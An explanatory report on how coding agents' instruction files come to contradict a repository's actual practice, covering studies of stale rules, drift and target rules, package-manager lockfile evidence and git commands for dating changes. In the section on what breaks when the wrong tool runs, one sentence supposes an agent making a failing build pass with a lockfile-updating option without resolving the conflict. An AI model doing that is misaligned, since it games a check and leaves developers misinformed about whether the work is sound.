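# When documented project rules contradict a repository's actual practice

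## What are a project's written rules, and what counts as its actual practice?

Coding agents are programs that use a language model to write and change software. Many projects keep a text file of instructions for them in the repository, the folder tree that holds the code and its history, and sometimes those instructions conflict with the rest of the repository. For example, a JavaScript project's instruction file, AGENTS.md, might contain the line "use npm" when nothing else in the repository refers to npm. npm is a package manager, a tool that downloads the libraries a project depends on. The repository instead has a pnpm-lock.yaml, the file in which pnpm, another package manager, records the exact version of every library it installed, and the automated build that checks each change runs pnpm. If a developer asks an agent to add a date-handling library, the agent has to run one of the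 two tools, and either choice conflicts with something in the repository.

### Instruction files

*Configuration Smells in AGENTS.md Files* (dos Santos, Costa et al., 2026) describes a coding agent as a language model combined with a harness. The model picks the next step, and the harness carries it out, for instance by searching the code or running a test, then returns the result to the model. This repeats until the task is finished. *Harness Engineering* (Barbaste, Darrigol et al., 2026) compares the source code of eleven such systems and defines the harness as everything in the agent except the model. Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex CLI are both harnesses in this sense.

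Each session starts with an empty context, so Anthropic's documentation for Claude Code recommends using the instruction file for anything a developer would otherwise have to explain again. It suggests adding a line when the agent makes the same mistake a second time, or when a code review catches something the agent should have known. The harness loads the file into the model's input at the start of every session, so a line added after one incident is included in every later task in the project, whoever runs it. Developers can also keep a user-level instruction file on their own machine, which applies to every project they open.

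*Writing an effective AGENTS.md* (Kearns, 2026) notes that the official guidance sets no mandatory sections and no schema. The sample on the AGENTS.md site lists pnpm commands for installing and testing, and a few points of style, such as "Single quotes, no semicolons". The best source on what projects actually write is a census, *What Open-Source Projects Tell Their Coding Agents* (Zarzycki, 2026). On average, 52.6% of a project's statements are rules, 29.8% are descriptions of the project, and 17.6% are references, such as commands and pointers to other documents. The median project has 818 words of these statements. Language models sorted the statements, and a human reviewer agreed with them on rule versus description only 82 to 83% of the time, so the split is approximate.

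An exact division would be hard to make, because descriptions of the code blend with instructions for the agent. Xu and Wu (2026) point out in *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents* that "Use print() for progress messages" has the grammar of a command but records how the code looked when someone wrote the line. "Run the tests before you commit", in contrast, governs what the agent does, so no change to the code can make it false. Claude Code can also draft the file itself from the conventions it finds in the repository, and an observation about the code can easily end up phrased as an order in such a file. Zarzycki found signs of this sort of generator in 15.8% of projects with instructions. In the census, 74.0% of directives give no reason, which leaves a later reader little basis for judging a directive that the code contradicts.

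Agent instruction files have spread quickly. *The Exponential Rise of Agent Instruction Files* (Sharma, 2026), a University of Washington count, found 1.4 million AGENTS.md files in public GitHub repositories on 27 November 2026, against about 20,000 in August 2025. Large projects often keep one per folder, so there are fewer projects than files; 719,000 of the files are at the top level of a repository. The same search found 1.1 million files named CLAUDE.md, the name that Claude Code looks for first. Many of these belong to small personal projects. Of the 100 repositories with the most stars, GitHub's measure of popularity, 52 had some kind of instruction file. Zarzycki's October 2026 census of 22,854 active repositories with at least 1,000 stars found a top-level AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md in 26.3% of them.

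Which file an agent receives depends on its harness. Codex CLI reads AGENTS.md. Since 18 September 2026 (version 2.1.277), Claude Code has also read AGENTS.md, but only if a folder has no CLAUDE.md, according to the announcement quoted in Sarajčić's *I don't want AGENTS.md* (2026). Anthropic's documentation says that a private CLAUDE.local.md also counts as a CLAUDE.md by default, so a developer's personal notes can stop Claude Code from reading the shared AGENTS.md for that developer. Most projects that have both names make one file point to the other, but Zarzycki found 598 that keep two files with separate contents. In those projects, a wrong line in AGENTS.md can reach Codex CLI but not Claude Code.

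### Traces of practice

A project's actual practice is what its developers do, as shown by the repository's code, lockfiles, build and test configuration, and recent commits. Each of these shows only part of the practice. A lockfile is a generated file, such as pnpm-lock.yaml, that lists the exact dependency versions a package manager installed.

| Trace | What it can show | What it leaves open |
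|---|---|---|
| Source code | How existing features handle logging, money, errors or imports, and how uniformly | Whether anyone still wants new code in that form |
| Lockfile | Which package manager produced it, and which versions it installed | Whether the file is a leftover from an earlier tool |
| Build configuration | The commands that run on every change | How developers work on their own machines |
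| Lint configuration | The style rules a program enforces, with their exceptions | Everything a program cannot check |
| Tests | The behaviour that the project expects of its code, and where the tests live | Conventions that do not affect behaviour |
| Commit history | When the rule and the code each changed, and which way the code is moving | The reason, unless a commit message gives one |

Lockfiles are useful because tools generate them, so they record what the tool did, regardless of what anyone intended. The *AGENTS.md* of PDM, a Python package manager, describes the project's lockfile as holding "exact versions with hashes", where the hashes are short fingerprints of the downloaded packages. Lint configuration often overlaps with the instruction file. When dos Santos and colleagues examined 100 popular projects, 62 of the instruction files repeated rules that linters or formatters already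 enforce. Those projects have two written versions of the same rules, one of which a program applies.

A planned change of tools tends to leave several traces at once, so a single stray lockfile is much weaker evidence of one. When OpenAI's Codex repository moved from npm to pnpm, Diop's *Migrate to pnpm for improved monorepo management* listed a new workspace file, a pnpm configuration, updated scripts, an updated workflow for the automated build, and a document about the migration.

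### What counts as a contradiction

A rule and a practice contradict each other when they concern the same thing in the same part of the repository and new work cannot satisfy both. Many apparent conflicts do not meet this test, but the npm line does, because the agent must install the library with one tool or the other.

Often the code contains no evidence of whether a project follows a written rule. A sample CLAUDE.md on Anthropic's training site contains the rule that dates cross the API, the interface between two programs, "as ISO 8601, never as formatted text". A service that doesn't send any dates yet neither follows nor breaks this rule. For rules about the agent's conduct, even later code won't provide the evidence, because no one can tell from source files whether an agent ran the type checker before it declared the work done.

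Other rules hold only in part of the repository. Ghimire and Damian (2026), in *Does the Agent's Map Match the Territory?*, checked rules about imports against the code of open-source projects. One of their examples is "never import tokio directly outside of runtime/" (tokio is a Rust library for running many tasks at once). Files inside runtime/ can import tokio without breaking this rule. A rule's limits may also come from a file-name pattern or the location of the file that contains it, rather than from its wording. Claude Code lets a team attach a rule to a pattern of file names, and about half of the AGENTS.md files in Sharma's count sit in subfolders of larger projects.

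A stated exception removes the conflict too, provided the reader finds it. In the census, 53.7% of projects with instructions state at least one exception in the file itself, but some exceptions are recorded elsewhere. Ghimire and Damian's checking program flagged 51 import rules as already broken on the day they were written. Human reviewers rejected 18 of these findings, commonly because the lint configuration contained an exception or because the import brought in only type definitions, which the checker should have ignored. So more than a third of the apparent contradictions came from misreading the rule, even though the study had first turned each rule into a precise check.

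Codebases with mixed styles are the hardest to classify. *The Working Set of a Coding Agent* (2026) lists points on which a written standard and working code can disagree, including whether money is stored as whole cents or as floating-point numbers (which cannot hold most decimal fractions exactly) and whether timestamps include a time zone. If half of a project's modules store cents, the other half store floating-point amounts, and the instruction file prescribes cents, the rule agrees with part of the code and settles a question that the code leaves open. No fixed proportion separates this case from a contradiction, but if forty modules used floating point and two used cents, most developers would say that the code contradicts the rule.

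### Stale rules, drift and target rules

A real contradiction has a history, and the history matters because it bears on what the team wants now.

A rule is stale if it matched the repository when someone wrote it but nobody updated it after the project deliberately changed its practice. Xu and Wu describe a case at Supabase, a database platform, whose developers moved their dashboard to version 19 of React, a library for building user interfaces. For 13 days afterwards, until the maintainers corrected it, a skill file (a set of instructions that agents load only for certain tasks) still listed the version as React 18 and included advice to skip React 19 patterns. *When Instruction Files Go Stale* (Mehtiyev, Tadesse and colleagues, 2026) uses "stale" in nearly the same sense, for a line that was once correct but that a later change to the code contradicted. This report adds the requirement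 that the change was deliberate, because code can also change in ways nobody decided on.

In that second situation, called drift, practice has departed from a rule that the team still wants followed. One commit in Ghimire and Damian's data imported a user-interface library directly, although a project rule required such imports to go through the project's own wrapper, a layer of code around the library. This is drift if the team still wants the wrapper used, but the commit alone doesn't show whether it does. Writers on software architecture often use "drift" more loosely, for any growing gap between the intended system and the built one.

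A target rule describes how new code should look while older code does not yet comply. One project in the same study bans imports of MUI, a library of interface components, with the remark "we are actively removing it". The code broke this rule in 132 places when the rule was written and in 74 when the researchers took their snapshot in early 2026. Another project's file describes its pkg/og folder as "being phased out", and 21 imports broke that rule on both dates. Neither rule is out of date, because neither was true of the code when the rules were written. Other files ban imports without such a remark. One bans Go's standard JSON package from the project's business code, where 107 imports break the rule. Ghimire and Damian cautiously read such rules as statements of the architecture a team is aiming for. They borrow a distinction from architecture research between prescriptive statements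 (what should be) and descriptive ones (what is), and observe that instruction files mix both in one list.

These cases look the same at any single point in time. "Use npm" could be left over from before a move to pnpm, a rule that somebody ignored, or the first step of a move back, and the line itself does not show which. *Context Rot in AI-Assisted Software Development* (Treude and Baltes, 2026) uses *context rot* for the gradual divergence between an instruction file and the project it describes. The term is useful, but it suggests that the file went out of date. Under drift, the code went wrong instead, and with a target rule nothing diverged, because the code had never matched the rule.

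### Convention conflicts and broken references

Contradictions also differ in what happens to someone who follows the rule. In a convention conflict, the rule prescribes one working way of writing code and the existing code uses another. Xu and Wu's standard example is an instruction file that prescribes print() for messages in a project where every module uses logging, Python's built-in system for recording events. Python accepts both, but code that runs can still be wrong. For example, storing money as floating-point numbers causes no errors when the code runs but can produce wrong totals. The npm case is similar, although it concerns a tool and not a style of code. `npm install` will usually run in a pnpm project, but it leaves a second lockfile, package-lock.json, beside the first.

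A broken reference names a command, file or folder that no longer exists. The AGENTS.md of pyflow, a program analysis tool, lists `pytest tests/ifds` as the command for one group of tests. Those tests moved to tests/analysis/ifds in July 2026, and Mehtiyev and colleagues found that the old line was still there after two later edits of the file. Treude and Baltes give further cases, including a conversion script that is no longer in the mistral.rs repository and a file path that no longer exists in rolldown. They also count references to missing functions and libraries. For example, Microsoft's pr-metrics project dropped the tsyringe library while its instructions still mentioned it.

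A stale rule can produce a convention conflict, as a leftover line about print() does, or be a broken reference, like the pyflow line. Mehtiyev and colleagues argue that the two differ in where the harm becomes visible. Following an old convention yields worse code, so someone has to judge the code, whereas a simple program can detect a dead path by checking whether the folder exists. Finding the right replacement can take more work. The pyflow tests had a new path, but Xu and Wu also report that an AGENTS.md in the Codex repository required agents for 24 days to update a document its developers had already deleted, so there was no new path to substitute.

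## How often do written rules and code disagree, and how does it come about?

Ghimire and Damian compared the instruction files of 3,346 open-source projects with the code and its history. They found that about 2% of the file and folder paths mentioned in the instruction files were wrong, but at least 18% of the rules about imports conflicted with the code on the day they were written. There is no comparable figure for conflicts over tools, style or workflow, such as a "use npm" line in a pnpm project.

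### Missing files and folders

Ghimire and Damian started from a public dataset of 36,710 GitHub projects that a language model had classified as real software rather than tutorials or homework. They collected the instruction files that agents load by default, dropped very short ones and those that only point to another file, and kept every project whose files name at least one path. The median project had 530 stars and 36 contributors, so the sample is mostly working projects little known outside their field.

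A program then extracted every mention of a file or folder (a "path claim") and looked it up in the repository as it stood in early 2026. Because some instruction files describe only one package of a larger repository, a path also counted as found if it matched the end of a longer path. The program could not find 2,182 of the 41,090 paths, or 5.3%.

Most of these were false alarms. The extractor was deliberately broad, so it also picked up placeholders, example paths and folders that exist only after a build. The first author reviewed a random sample of 180 missing paths to estimate how many were real errors. In 76 of them (42%), the text presented the path as an existing part of the repository, but it was not there. Multiplying 5.3% by 42% gives the estimate of 2.2%, with a 95% interval of 1.9 to 2.6%. The author also checked 100 paths that the program had found, and 99 were correct.

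The same method applied to READMEs, the files that introduce a project to human readers, gave a raw missing rate of 12.2%. Only 29% of the reviewed cases were real errors, because READMEs often show paths in the reader's own project. This lowers the estimate to 3.5% (2.7 to 4.6%). Ghimire and Damian treat this rate as similar to the one for instruction files, which seems right given how close the intervals are.

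Ghimire and Damian replayed the history of each file and estimated that 56% of the real errors in paths had been wrong from the start, while 44% had become wrong when the code changed. Some paths were wrong from the start because someone had renamed the file before the line was written. Others point to folders from a planned layout that nobody built, which makes them close to target rules. Some name files that "seem invented" and are just mistakes.

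The study also followed 44,732 paths that were correct when written, for a median of 1.7 months each. In that time, 1,151 of them (2.6%) went stale because a developer or an agent moved or deleted the file or folder. Where the date is known, half of the stale paths went stale within 20 days of being added. Ghimire and Damian suggest that developers may still be reorganising the code when they write the file containing these paths. The short follow-up also contributes to this pattern, because it would miss most paths that went stale later.

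By the end of the study, someone had corrected or removed 706 of the 1,151 stale paths (61%). Of these fixes, 61% came in the same commit as the code change, 75% came on the same day, and only 8% took more than 30 days. The other 445 paths were still wrong at the end, a median of 59 days after the file or folder had disappeared. Since the median file was observed for only 67 days, many of these paths probably stayed wrong for much longer. If the person who moves the code doesn't also update the instruction file, the error is likely to stay for months. The correction rate also varied by type of file, from 73% for AGENTS.md and 59% for CLAUDE.md to 43% for GitHub Copilot's instruction files, for reasons the study does not establish.

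### Import rules that the code already broke

Rules about imports took more work to check, because an automated check has to specify exactly which folders a rule covers and what it forbids. Ghimire and Damian used a keyword filter to select 1,645 candidate sentences. A language model, Claude Opus 5.5, identified 357 of them as rules about imports and translated them into a checkable form where it could. The first author then reviewed every translation. About half of the 357 could not be checked, for example because they named a part of the system that matched no folder. The remaining 184 rules came from 115 projects; 126 restrict imports between parts of the project, and 58 restrict the use of an outside library.

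A program that used no language model then read the import statements in each project's production code, once at the commit that introduced the rule and again in early 2026.

- 129 rules held from the day they were written.
- 51 rules were already broken on that day, and 50 of them were still broken at the end.
- 4 rules held at first and were broken later.

Human review cut the 51 to 33, or 18% of all the rules. The language model proposed a label for each one and cited evidence, the first author opened the repository and decided, and an outside reviewer checked the decisions. The reviewer accepted 49 of the 51 labels but could see the first author's answers, which tends to raise agreement.

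The true share is probably higher than 18%. In a sample of 40 rules that had passed the program's check, the reviewers found 5 with a violation the program had missed. If the same proportion applied to all 129 rules that passed, about 16 more rules would be broken.

In 26 of the 33 confirmed cases, every offending import was older than the project's first instruction file, so the code already violated the rule when someone wrote the rule down. Of the 33 rules, 24 came from commits with no visible trace of an agent, so careless generation by an agent is unlikely to be the main cause.

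These rules cannot be stale, since they never matched the code. Many are probably target rules. Rules about outside libraries were broken from the start more often than rules about internal boundaries (24% against 15%), and several of them describe a move away from a library, which is consistent with their being targets. But the timing alone does not prove that a rule was a target. Its author may have believed that the code complied, or the team may have had the rule for years, in a contributor guide or just in conversation, while the code drifted away from it. An instruction file's history starts too late to separate these explanations.

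Code rarely drifted from a rule after the rule was written down. Ghimire and Damian found 7,480 later commits that touched code covered by a rule, and confirmed that 14 of them added a violation, or about one in 530. Commits with traces of an agent did so slightly more often than other commits (0.29% against 0.16%), but with so few cases the difference could easily be chance. The observation period was also only two months, and a rule that has been in place for three years has had many more chances to be broken.

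The contrast with paths is large, probably because wrong paths cause visible failures. An agent that looks for a missing folder gets an error, and somebody may then correct the documented path. An import that breaks a rule usually still works, so the code can keep breaking the rule in many places without anyone having to deal with it.

### Why another study found stale references in 23% of repositories

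Treude and Baltes flagged stale references to code in 23.0% of 356 repositories, but this measures something different from the 2.2% figure.

Treude and Baltes used DOCER, an existing program for finding outdated names in READMEs and wikis, without adapting it. The program extracts anything that looks like the name of a function, constant, script or file. It then searches for each name in the source code as it was when the instruction file was first added, and again in the current version. A name counts as stale if it appears in the earlier version but not the current one. Of the 18,048 names found in the earlier version, 230 (1.27%) were stale.

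Those 230 names were spread over 82 of the 356 repositories, so 23.0% of repositories had at least one flagged reference, while 2.2% of individual paths were wrong. Repositories in Treude and Baltes's sample averaged about 51 references each, so many can contain an error even when the error rate is low. The median affected repository had exactly one flagged reference.

The two studies agree quite well when compared in the same units. In Ghimire and Damian's sample, 28% of projects had at least one path that the program could not find. About 1.1% of individual path references had gone stale and were still uncorrected, close to the 1.27% for names of code elements. None of these figures is corrected for false alarms.

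That correction would lower the 23.0%. One author inspected 50 of the flagged names and judged only 32 (64%) genuine; many of the rest were ordinary English words that had happened to appear in the code. Other features of the method make the figure too low. DOCER's two-point comparison misses references that developers added in later edits, and it discards references that were wrong from the start, which were the larger group among the wrong paths. Treude and Baltes call the result "a feasibility signal rather than a precise prevalence". It is good evidence that stale references are easy to find, but not a reliable estimate of the share of instructions that are out of date.

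### How often teams edit their instruction files

Stale rules are often explained by teams writing an instruction file once and then forgetting about it, but the published figures on this appear to conflict. *A Few Pages of Markdown* (Denisov-Blanch, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) found that 73.8% of AI configuration files at a group of companies never changed after their first commit, while Zarzycki found that 81.8% of instruction sets had been edited. The findings differ mostly because the studies counted different things.

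| Source | Never edited | What was counted | Population |
|---|---|---|---|
| Denisov-Blanch and colleagues | 73.8% | Each AI configuration file, including settings, commands and skills | Private repositories of 27 companies, January 2025 to February 2026 |
| Ghimire and Damian | 38% | Each instruction file | Open-source projects, early 2026 |
| dos Santos and colleagues | 24% | One instruction file per project | 100 popular open-source projects, files collected from January 2026 |
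| Zarzycki | 18.2% | A project's AGENTS.md and CLAUDE.md taken together | Active projects with at least 1,000 stars, October 2026 |

The 73.8% figure is the least relevant to instruction files because it includes every small command or skill file that a company added for its AI tools. A few repositories had a lot of these. Going by the study's averages, 38 heavily configured repositories held more than half of all the files. Xu and Wu cite the figure as describing 441 company repositories, but most of those had no classifiable AI configuration, and the analysis of file histories used 196 that did.

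The other figures differ mainly in how popular the projects were, how old the files were and what was counted as one unit. Projects with thousands of stars have more people to notice a wrong line. Files in the October 2026 census had also had more time to change than those that Ghimire and Damian followed for a median of 67 days. Zarzycki combined the two files, so an edit to either one should be enough to count the set as edited. Counted separately, 20.0% of AGENTS.md files and 32.3% of CLAUDE.md files had only one commit, and the CLAUDE.md figure is not far from 38%. The instruction file in a typical open-source project has therefore probably been edited at least once. Company projects may be different, but we can't tell from the 73.8% figure.

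An instruction file with only one commit may still be accurate. Dos Santos and colleagues include such files in their catalogue of "configuration smells", features of an instruction file that suggest a problem. They compiled six smells from 14 articles by practitioners and found at least one in 91 of their 100 projects. They call the smell for unedited files Init Fossilization, after the /init command that generates a first draft, and found it in 24 projects. All 24 were still active, and two had made more than 1,500 commits since adding the file. The code had plenty of opportunity to change, but the researchers did not check whether any line in the files had become false.

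### Why edited files still contain old rules

Editing an instruction file often leaves its old lines in place. Chakrabarti (2026), in *Why Does CLAUDE.md Keep Growing?*, traced 247,694 instructions through the histories of 1,867 repositories. The number of instructions in the average file more than tripled over its lifetime. Of the instructions that disappeared, 67.2% did so in rewrites where a single commit removed at least three quarters of the file.

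Outside those rewrites, an instruction became less likely to be deleted as it got older. If maintainers regularly removed outdated rules, older instructions should be more likely to be deleted, since they have had more time to become wrong. Chakrabarti's explanation is that people forget why a line is there and so are afraid to remove it. The historical data fit this explanation better than the alternatives he tested, but they are only correlational.

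Besides the outdated test command in pyflow, Mehtiyev and colleagues studied a wrong code location in a project called cog, which remained through 13 later edits to the file it was written in, and an outdated procedure in aghub, which remained through four. They chose these lines because they were stale, so the cases show that stale lines can persist but not how often they do.

Accumulation can also make a file contradict itself. Dos Santos and colleagues confirmed contradictory instructions in 16 of their 100 files. In the file for inkline, a library of interface components, one line puts new components in `packages/ui/components` and another puts them in `packages/components`. At least one of those lines probably conflicts with what the project really does. Such contradictions were most common in long files, and 81% of the files that had them were over the researchers' limit of 200 lines.

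Chakrabarti's finding that old instructions tend to stay is in some tension with Ghimire and Damian's finding that 61% of stale paths get fixed. This is probably because paths are unusually easy to maintain. A developer who renames a folder will often search the repository for the old name and find it in the instruction file. A team that switches from print() to logging has no equally obvious reason to check that file.

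Even well-run projects miss such lines for a while. The outdated React 18 line at Supabase stayed for 13 days, and the Codex repository's reference to a deleted document stayed for 24. Xu and Wu collected these two cases and a third from the same projects, all from 2026, and the maintainers eventually corrected the file in all three. Both delays are long compared with the same-day fixes typical for paths. A check for missing files could have caught the reference to the deleted document, but not the wrong React version. Xu and Wu could only date cases that somebody had corrected, so their examples leave out any stale lines that nobody has noticed.

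### Conflicts that nobody has counted

Researchers have counted wrong paths and forbidden imports because programs can check them, but most rules are about other things. In Zarzycki's census, 74.4% of the projects with instructions had a rule about code conventions, 72.6% had one about building, environment or delivery, and 67.3% had one about how the agent should work. Ghimire and Damian found checkable import rules in only about 3% of their projects.

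It is not known how often "use npm" appears in a project with a pnpm lockfile, or how often a style rule contradicts most of the existing code. Treude and Baltes list dependency versions and behavioural conventions among the problems still to be studied. Zarzycki likewise leaves to future work the question of whether projects follow their own instructions.

Two studies come close to measuring how often written rules and code disagree, but they examine agents' compliance rather than that of whole repositories. *Do They Do as They Are Told?* (Voria, Kashiwa and colleagues, 2026) checked whether 6,541 commits by agents in 268 repositories followed the instructions in force at the time. The results cover agents' new work but don't show whether the older code had complied. *ContextCov* (Sharma, 2026) turned written rules, such as "Use pnpm, not npm", into automatic checks and tested whether agents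 obeyed them on 300 benchmark tasks.

Voria and colleagues also show why a full count would be difficult. They extracted 14,902 instructions, of which at most 44% were explicit, concrete and verifiable from the files a commit changes. Instructions about building and running the project were especially hard to verify, because running a command such as a linter leaves no trace in the code. Conflicts over tools should be easier to count, at least where a program can compare the package manager named in the instruction file with the lockfile. Style conflicts are somewhere in between, because someone has to decide how much of the code must differ from a rule to count as a conflict.

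The 18% figure for import rules may not hold for these other kinds. Teams have most reason to forbid an import when the code already contains it, so import rules may be broken from the start unusually often. But style rules that began as descriptions of the existing code should have been correct when written. If they are wrong now, it is more likely because the project changed its style or the code drifted.

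## How can one tell an outdated rule from code that has drifted or a change still under way?

An outdated rule, code that has drifted and a change still under way look the same in the current files, so distinguishing them requires evidence from the repository's history. The table gives the usual pattern for each kind of evidence. Every row has exceptions, so relying on several rows is safer than relying on one.

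| Evidence | Stale rule | Drift | Target rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code on the day someone wrote the rule | Followed it | Usually followed it | Already broke it |
| How practice changed | One reviewed change or a planned series | Small steps, inside commits about other things | Old code moves towards the rule, or has not started to |
| Build and lint configuration | Fits the new practice | Often still fits the rule | May enforce the rule, with exceptions for old files |
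| Violations over time | Jump at the switch and stay high | Rise gradually | Fall, or stay flat while new code complies |
| Wording | Often a bare command | May give a reason that still holds | May mention a move, such as "being phased out" |

### Whether the rule was ever true

The most useful check is whether the code followed the rule when someone wrote the rule. If it did, the rule did not start as a target, and practice must have changed later, either on purpose (a stale rule) or without a decision (drift). If the code already broke the rule, the rule can't be stale and is probably a target rule, though a mistake by the rule's author or drift from an older version of the rule can look the same.

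`git blame`, the command that shows who last changed each line of a file, can make an old rule look new because it gives the date of the latest edit, even if that edit only fixed a typo. Searching the history for the rule's text mostly avoids this. Searching outside the instruction file also helps, because the team may have copied the rule from a contributor guide that is several years older.

Treude and Baltes's two-point comparison is a simple version of this check. If a name was there at first and is missing now, the line that mentions it did not begin as a plan. The comparison doesn't show when the name disappeared or whether anybody intended it to. In one of their examples, the name of the tsyringe library is missing from the project's build configuration as well as its source code, which suggests that somebody removed the library on purpose.

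### How practice changed

When a team decides to change a practice, it usually does so in one large commit or a short series, with titles that name the change and a pull request in which somebody approved it. Drift tends to come from commits about other things, such as a bug fix that adds a forbidden import. Git doesn't store reviews, but when GitHub merges a pull request as a single commit, it normally puts the pull request's number in the commit title, and that number can be used to find the discussion.

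Commit size doesn't always show whether a change was deliberate. Careful teams split a large migration into dozens of small commits, and an agent can rewrite a whole folder in a single commit that nobody reads closely. Configuration changes help show intent, because a developer who edits the automated build changes what happens to everyone's next commit, which is hard to do without noticing.

Lint configuration can show whether a rule is still in force. Ghimire and Damian quote a rule marked "enforced by ESLint no-restricted-imports" (ESLint checks JavaScript code). If a linter rejects new violations and lists exceptions for old files, the team most likely still wants the rule. If the linter requires the opposite, the rule is almost certainly out of date.

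A rule's wording helps most when it includes a reason, because a reader can often check whether the reason still applies. The reason in "Use npm, because the deployment server has no pnpm" no longer applies once somebody installs pnpm on the server. If the server still lacks pnpm, a pnpm lockfile in the repository is more likely to be drift. Most rules in instruction files don't give a reason. The phrase "being phased out" is the most direct sign of a target rule, but it doesn't include a date, and a team can abandon the change without removing the sentence.

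### What the npm and pnpm files show

Diagnosing a "use npm" line in a pnpm project depends on what the two package managers write and check. According to npm's *package-lock.json* page, npm automatically generates package-lock.json whenever it changes package.json, which lists the libraries a project depends on, or node_modules, which holds the installed copies. The lockfile records each installed package's exact version, the address it came from and a hash of its contents. pnpm describes pnpm-lock.yaml as its equivalent file.

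Package managers write lockfiles automatically, so a lockfile alone proves only that somebody ran the tool. A developer who types `npm install` out of habit creates a package-lock.json and may commit it by accident. A lockfile that developers have updated with every new dependency for a year is much better evidence that the project uses that tool, and a build that installs from the lockfile is better still.

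The build is good evidence because it normally uses a frozen install, in which the package manager installs from the lockfile without changing it and stops if the lockfile and package.json disagree. According to pnpm's install documentation, this is the default in automated builds when the repository has a pnpm lockfile. npm has a separate command for this, `npm ci`, which according to npm never writes to package.json or package-lock.json. So if a project's build runs `pnpm install` with the default settings and keeps passing, someone has been keeping pnpm-lock.yaml in step with package.json.

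A package.json file can also name the project's package manager in its packageManager field. Node.js, which runs JavaScript outside a browser, defines the field as the tool that developers should expect to use on the project, according to documentation quoted in the GitHub discussion *packageManager field is too limited*. Developers usually set the field deliberately, but Corepack, a tool that selects the right package manager for each project, can fill it in automatically if a developer turns on that option.

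By default, the packageManager field doesn't stop an agent from running `npm install` in a project where the field names pnpm. Corepack checks the field when a developer calls pnpm or Yarn (another package manager), and if the project uses a different one, it asks the developer to run the command again with the right tool. It doesn't intercept npm unless a developer has set that up. Node.js also stopped including Corepack from version 25, according to Node.js' *Corepack* page. pnpm reads the field too, but by default it responds to a version mismatch by downloading and running the pnpm version that the field names, according to pnpm's *CLI & Node.js Settings* page.

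Two other settings can block npm. One is devEngines, a newer field in *package.json*. If it names a package manager other than npm, npm fails before installing anything or running a project script, unless the project has reduced the check to a warning or turned it off, according to npm's *package.json* page. The other is a small script, documented by pnpm, that runs before an install and rejects other package managers.

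The script may not block every `npm install` command. In a forum post, *only-allow doesn't block other package managers*, a user reports that it blocked a plain `npm install` but allowed `npm install` followed by a package name, which is the form an agent would use to add a library. The blocked command still created a package-lock.json. One user's report is weak evidence about the script. But if a repository contains either setting, the team almost certainly chose pnpm, because blocking npm is a deliberate step.

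### What breaks if the agent runs the wrong tool

Suppose the agent follows the instruction file and adds a date-handling library with `npm install date-fns`. npm adds the library to package.json and writes a package-lock.json, but it doesn't update pnpm-lock.yaml. The agent's tests may pass, but when the automated build runs pnpm, the install fails because package.json lists a dependency that pnpm-lock.yaml lacks.

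The forum thread *Deploy fails with ERR_PNPM_OUTDATED_LOCKFILE* shows the same error on the hosting service Vercel, in a project that had just switched from the package manager Bun to pnpm. The error message mentions an option that lets pnpm update the lockfile during the build. An agent that used this option might get the build to pass without resolving the conflict.

Other problems are harder to notice:

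- **Different versions.** Without a lockfile of its own, npm chooses versions from the ranges in package.json, so the agent may test against different versions from the ones the team uses.
- **Missing overrides.** A team can force a particular version of a library, for example to avoid a security flaw. pnpm accepts such overrides in its own settings file, pnpm-workspace.yaml, but npm reads them only from the top-level package.json.
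- **Undeclared libraries.** npm's default folder layout lets code import a library that the project never declared, as long as another library brought it in. With pnpm's stricter default layout, the same import can fail.

An agent can also make the reverse mistake and add a library with pnpm in a project that really uses npm. package-lock.json then falls behind package.json, and `npm ci` exits with an error.

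### Dating the rule and the switch

These git commands find the relevant dates. The parts in angle brackets stand for commit identifiers that the earlier commands print.

```
# When did the rule's text enter or leave the instruction files?
git log --reverse --format='%h %cs %s' -S'use npm' -- AGENTS.md CLAUDE.md

# Which lockfiles existed in the commit that added the rule?
git ls-tree --name-only <rule-commit> package-lock.json pnpm-lock.yaml

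# When did each lockfile appear or disappear?
git log --no-renames --diff-filter=AD --name-status \
  --format='%h %cs %s' -- package-lock.json pnpm-lock.yaml

# What else changed in the commit that added pnpm-lock.yaml?
git show --stat <switch-commit>

# Who last changed package-lock.json, and when?
git log -1 --format='%h %cs %an' -- package-lock.json
```

The `-S` option finds commits that changed how many times a piece of text occurs, so it skips edits that leave the rule's wording alone. It is case-sensitive and needs exact text. The second command is the most important because it shows whether the rule was true when someone wrote it. If only package-lock.json existed then, "use npm" probably described real practice, but if only pnpm-lock.yaml existed, the line is a target rule or a mistake.

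These commands need the full history. Automated environments often download only the latest commit to save time, which makes every line and file appear to date from that commit. `git rev-parse --is-shallow-repository` prints "true" if the history is incomplete, and `git fetch --unshallow` downloads the rest.

### An illustrative calculation

Suppose the commands show that somebody wrote "use npm" in November 2025, when the repository had only a package-lock.json. In May 2026, a reviewed commit added pnpm-lock.yaml and changed the automated build to pnpm. Bayes' rule combines this evidence with a prior guess about which explanation is correct. For each explanation, one multiplies the prior probability by the likelihood (the probability of seeing this evidence if the explanation were true), then divides by the sum of these products for all the explanations. The numbers here are illustrative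 and do not come from any study.

| Explanation | Prior | Likelihood | Product | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stale rule | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.300 | 94% |
| Drift | 0.3 | 0.05 | 0.015 | 5% |
| Target rule | 0.2 | 0.02 | 0.004 | 1% |

The products add up to 0.319, and 0.300 divided by 0.319 is about 94%. The likelihood is high for a stale rule because a deliberate switch often leaves this evidence. It is low for drift because a developer who ignored a rule the team still wanted would seldom get approval to change the build. It is lowest for a target rule because the project did use npm when somebody wrote the line. The 0.02 allows for unusual histories, such as a team that moved to pnpm, decided to move back, and kept the old line as the plan.

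The result depends more on the likelihoods than on the priors. With priors of 0.2 for stale, 0.3 for drift and 0.5 for target, the stale explanation still has a probability of 83%. The calculation treats the whole switch as one piece of evidence because the same person changed the lockfile and the build at once, for the same reason. Multiplying in a separate factor for each would overstate the evidence.

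The calculation does not yet include whether package-lock.json is still in the repository. A deliberate switch would usually include deleting it, so a leftover file should weaken the conclusion, by an amount that depends on whether anyone still updates it. Each cell in the next table gives the values for stale, drift and target, in that order, again with illustrative likelihoods.

| State of package-lock.json | Likelihoods | Updated result |
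|---|---|---|
| Deleted | 0.78, 0.20, 0.20 | 98%, 1%, under 1% |
| Present, but unchanged since the switch | 0.20, 0.30, 0.30 | 91%, 7%, 2% |
| Present, and changed regularly since | 0.02, 0.50, 0.50 | 39%, 48%, 13% |

A second lockfile that developers keep up to date suggests that part of the team still installs with npm and may think the rule is right. An untouched one hardly matters, since people often forget to delete files.

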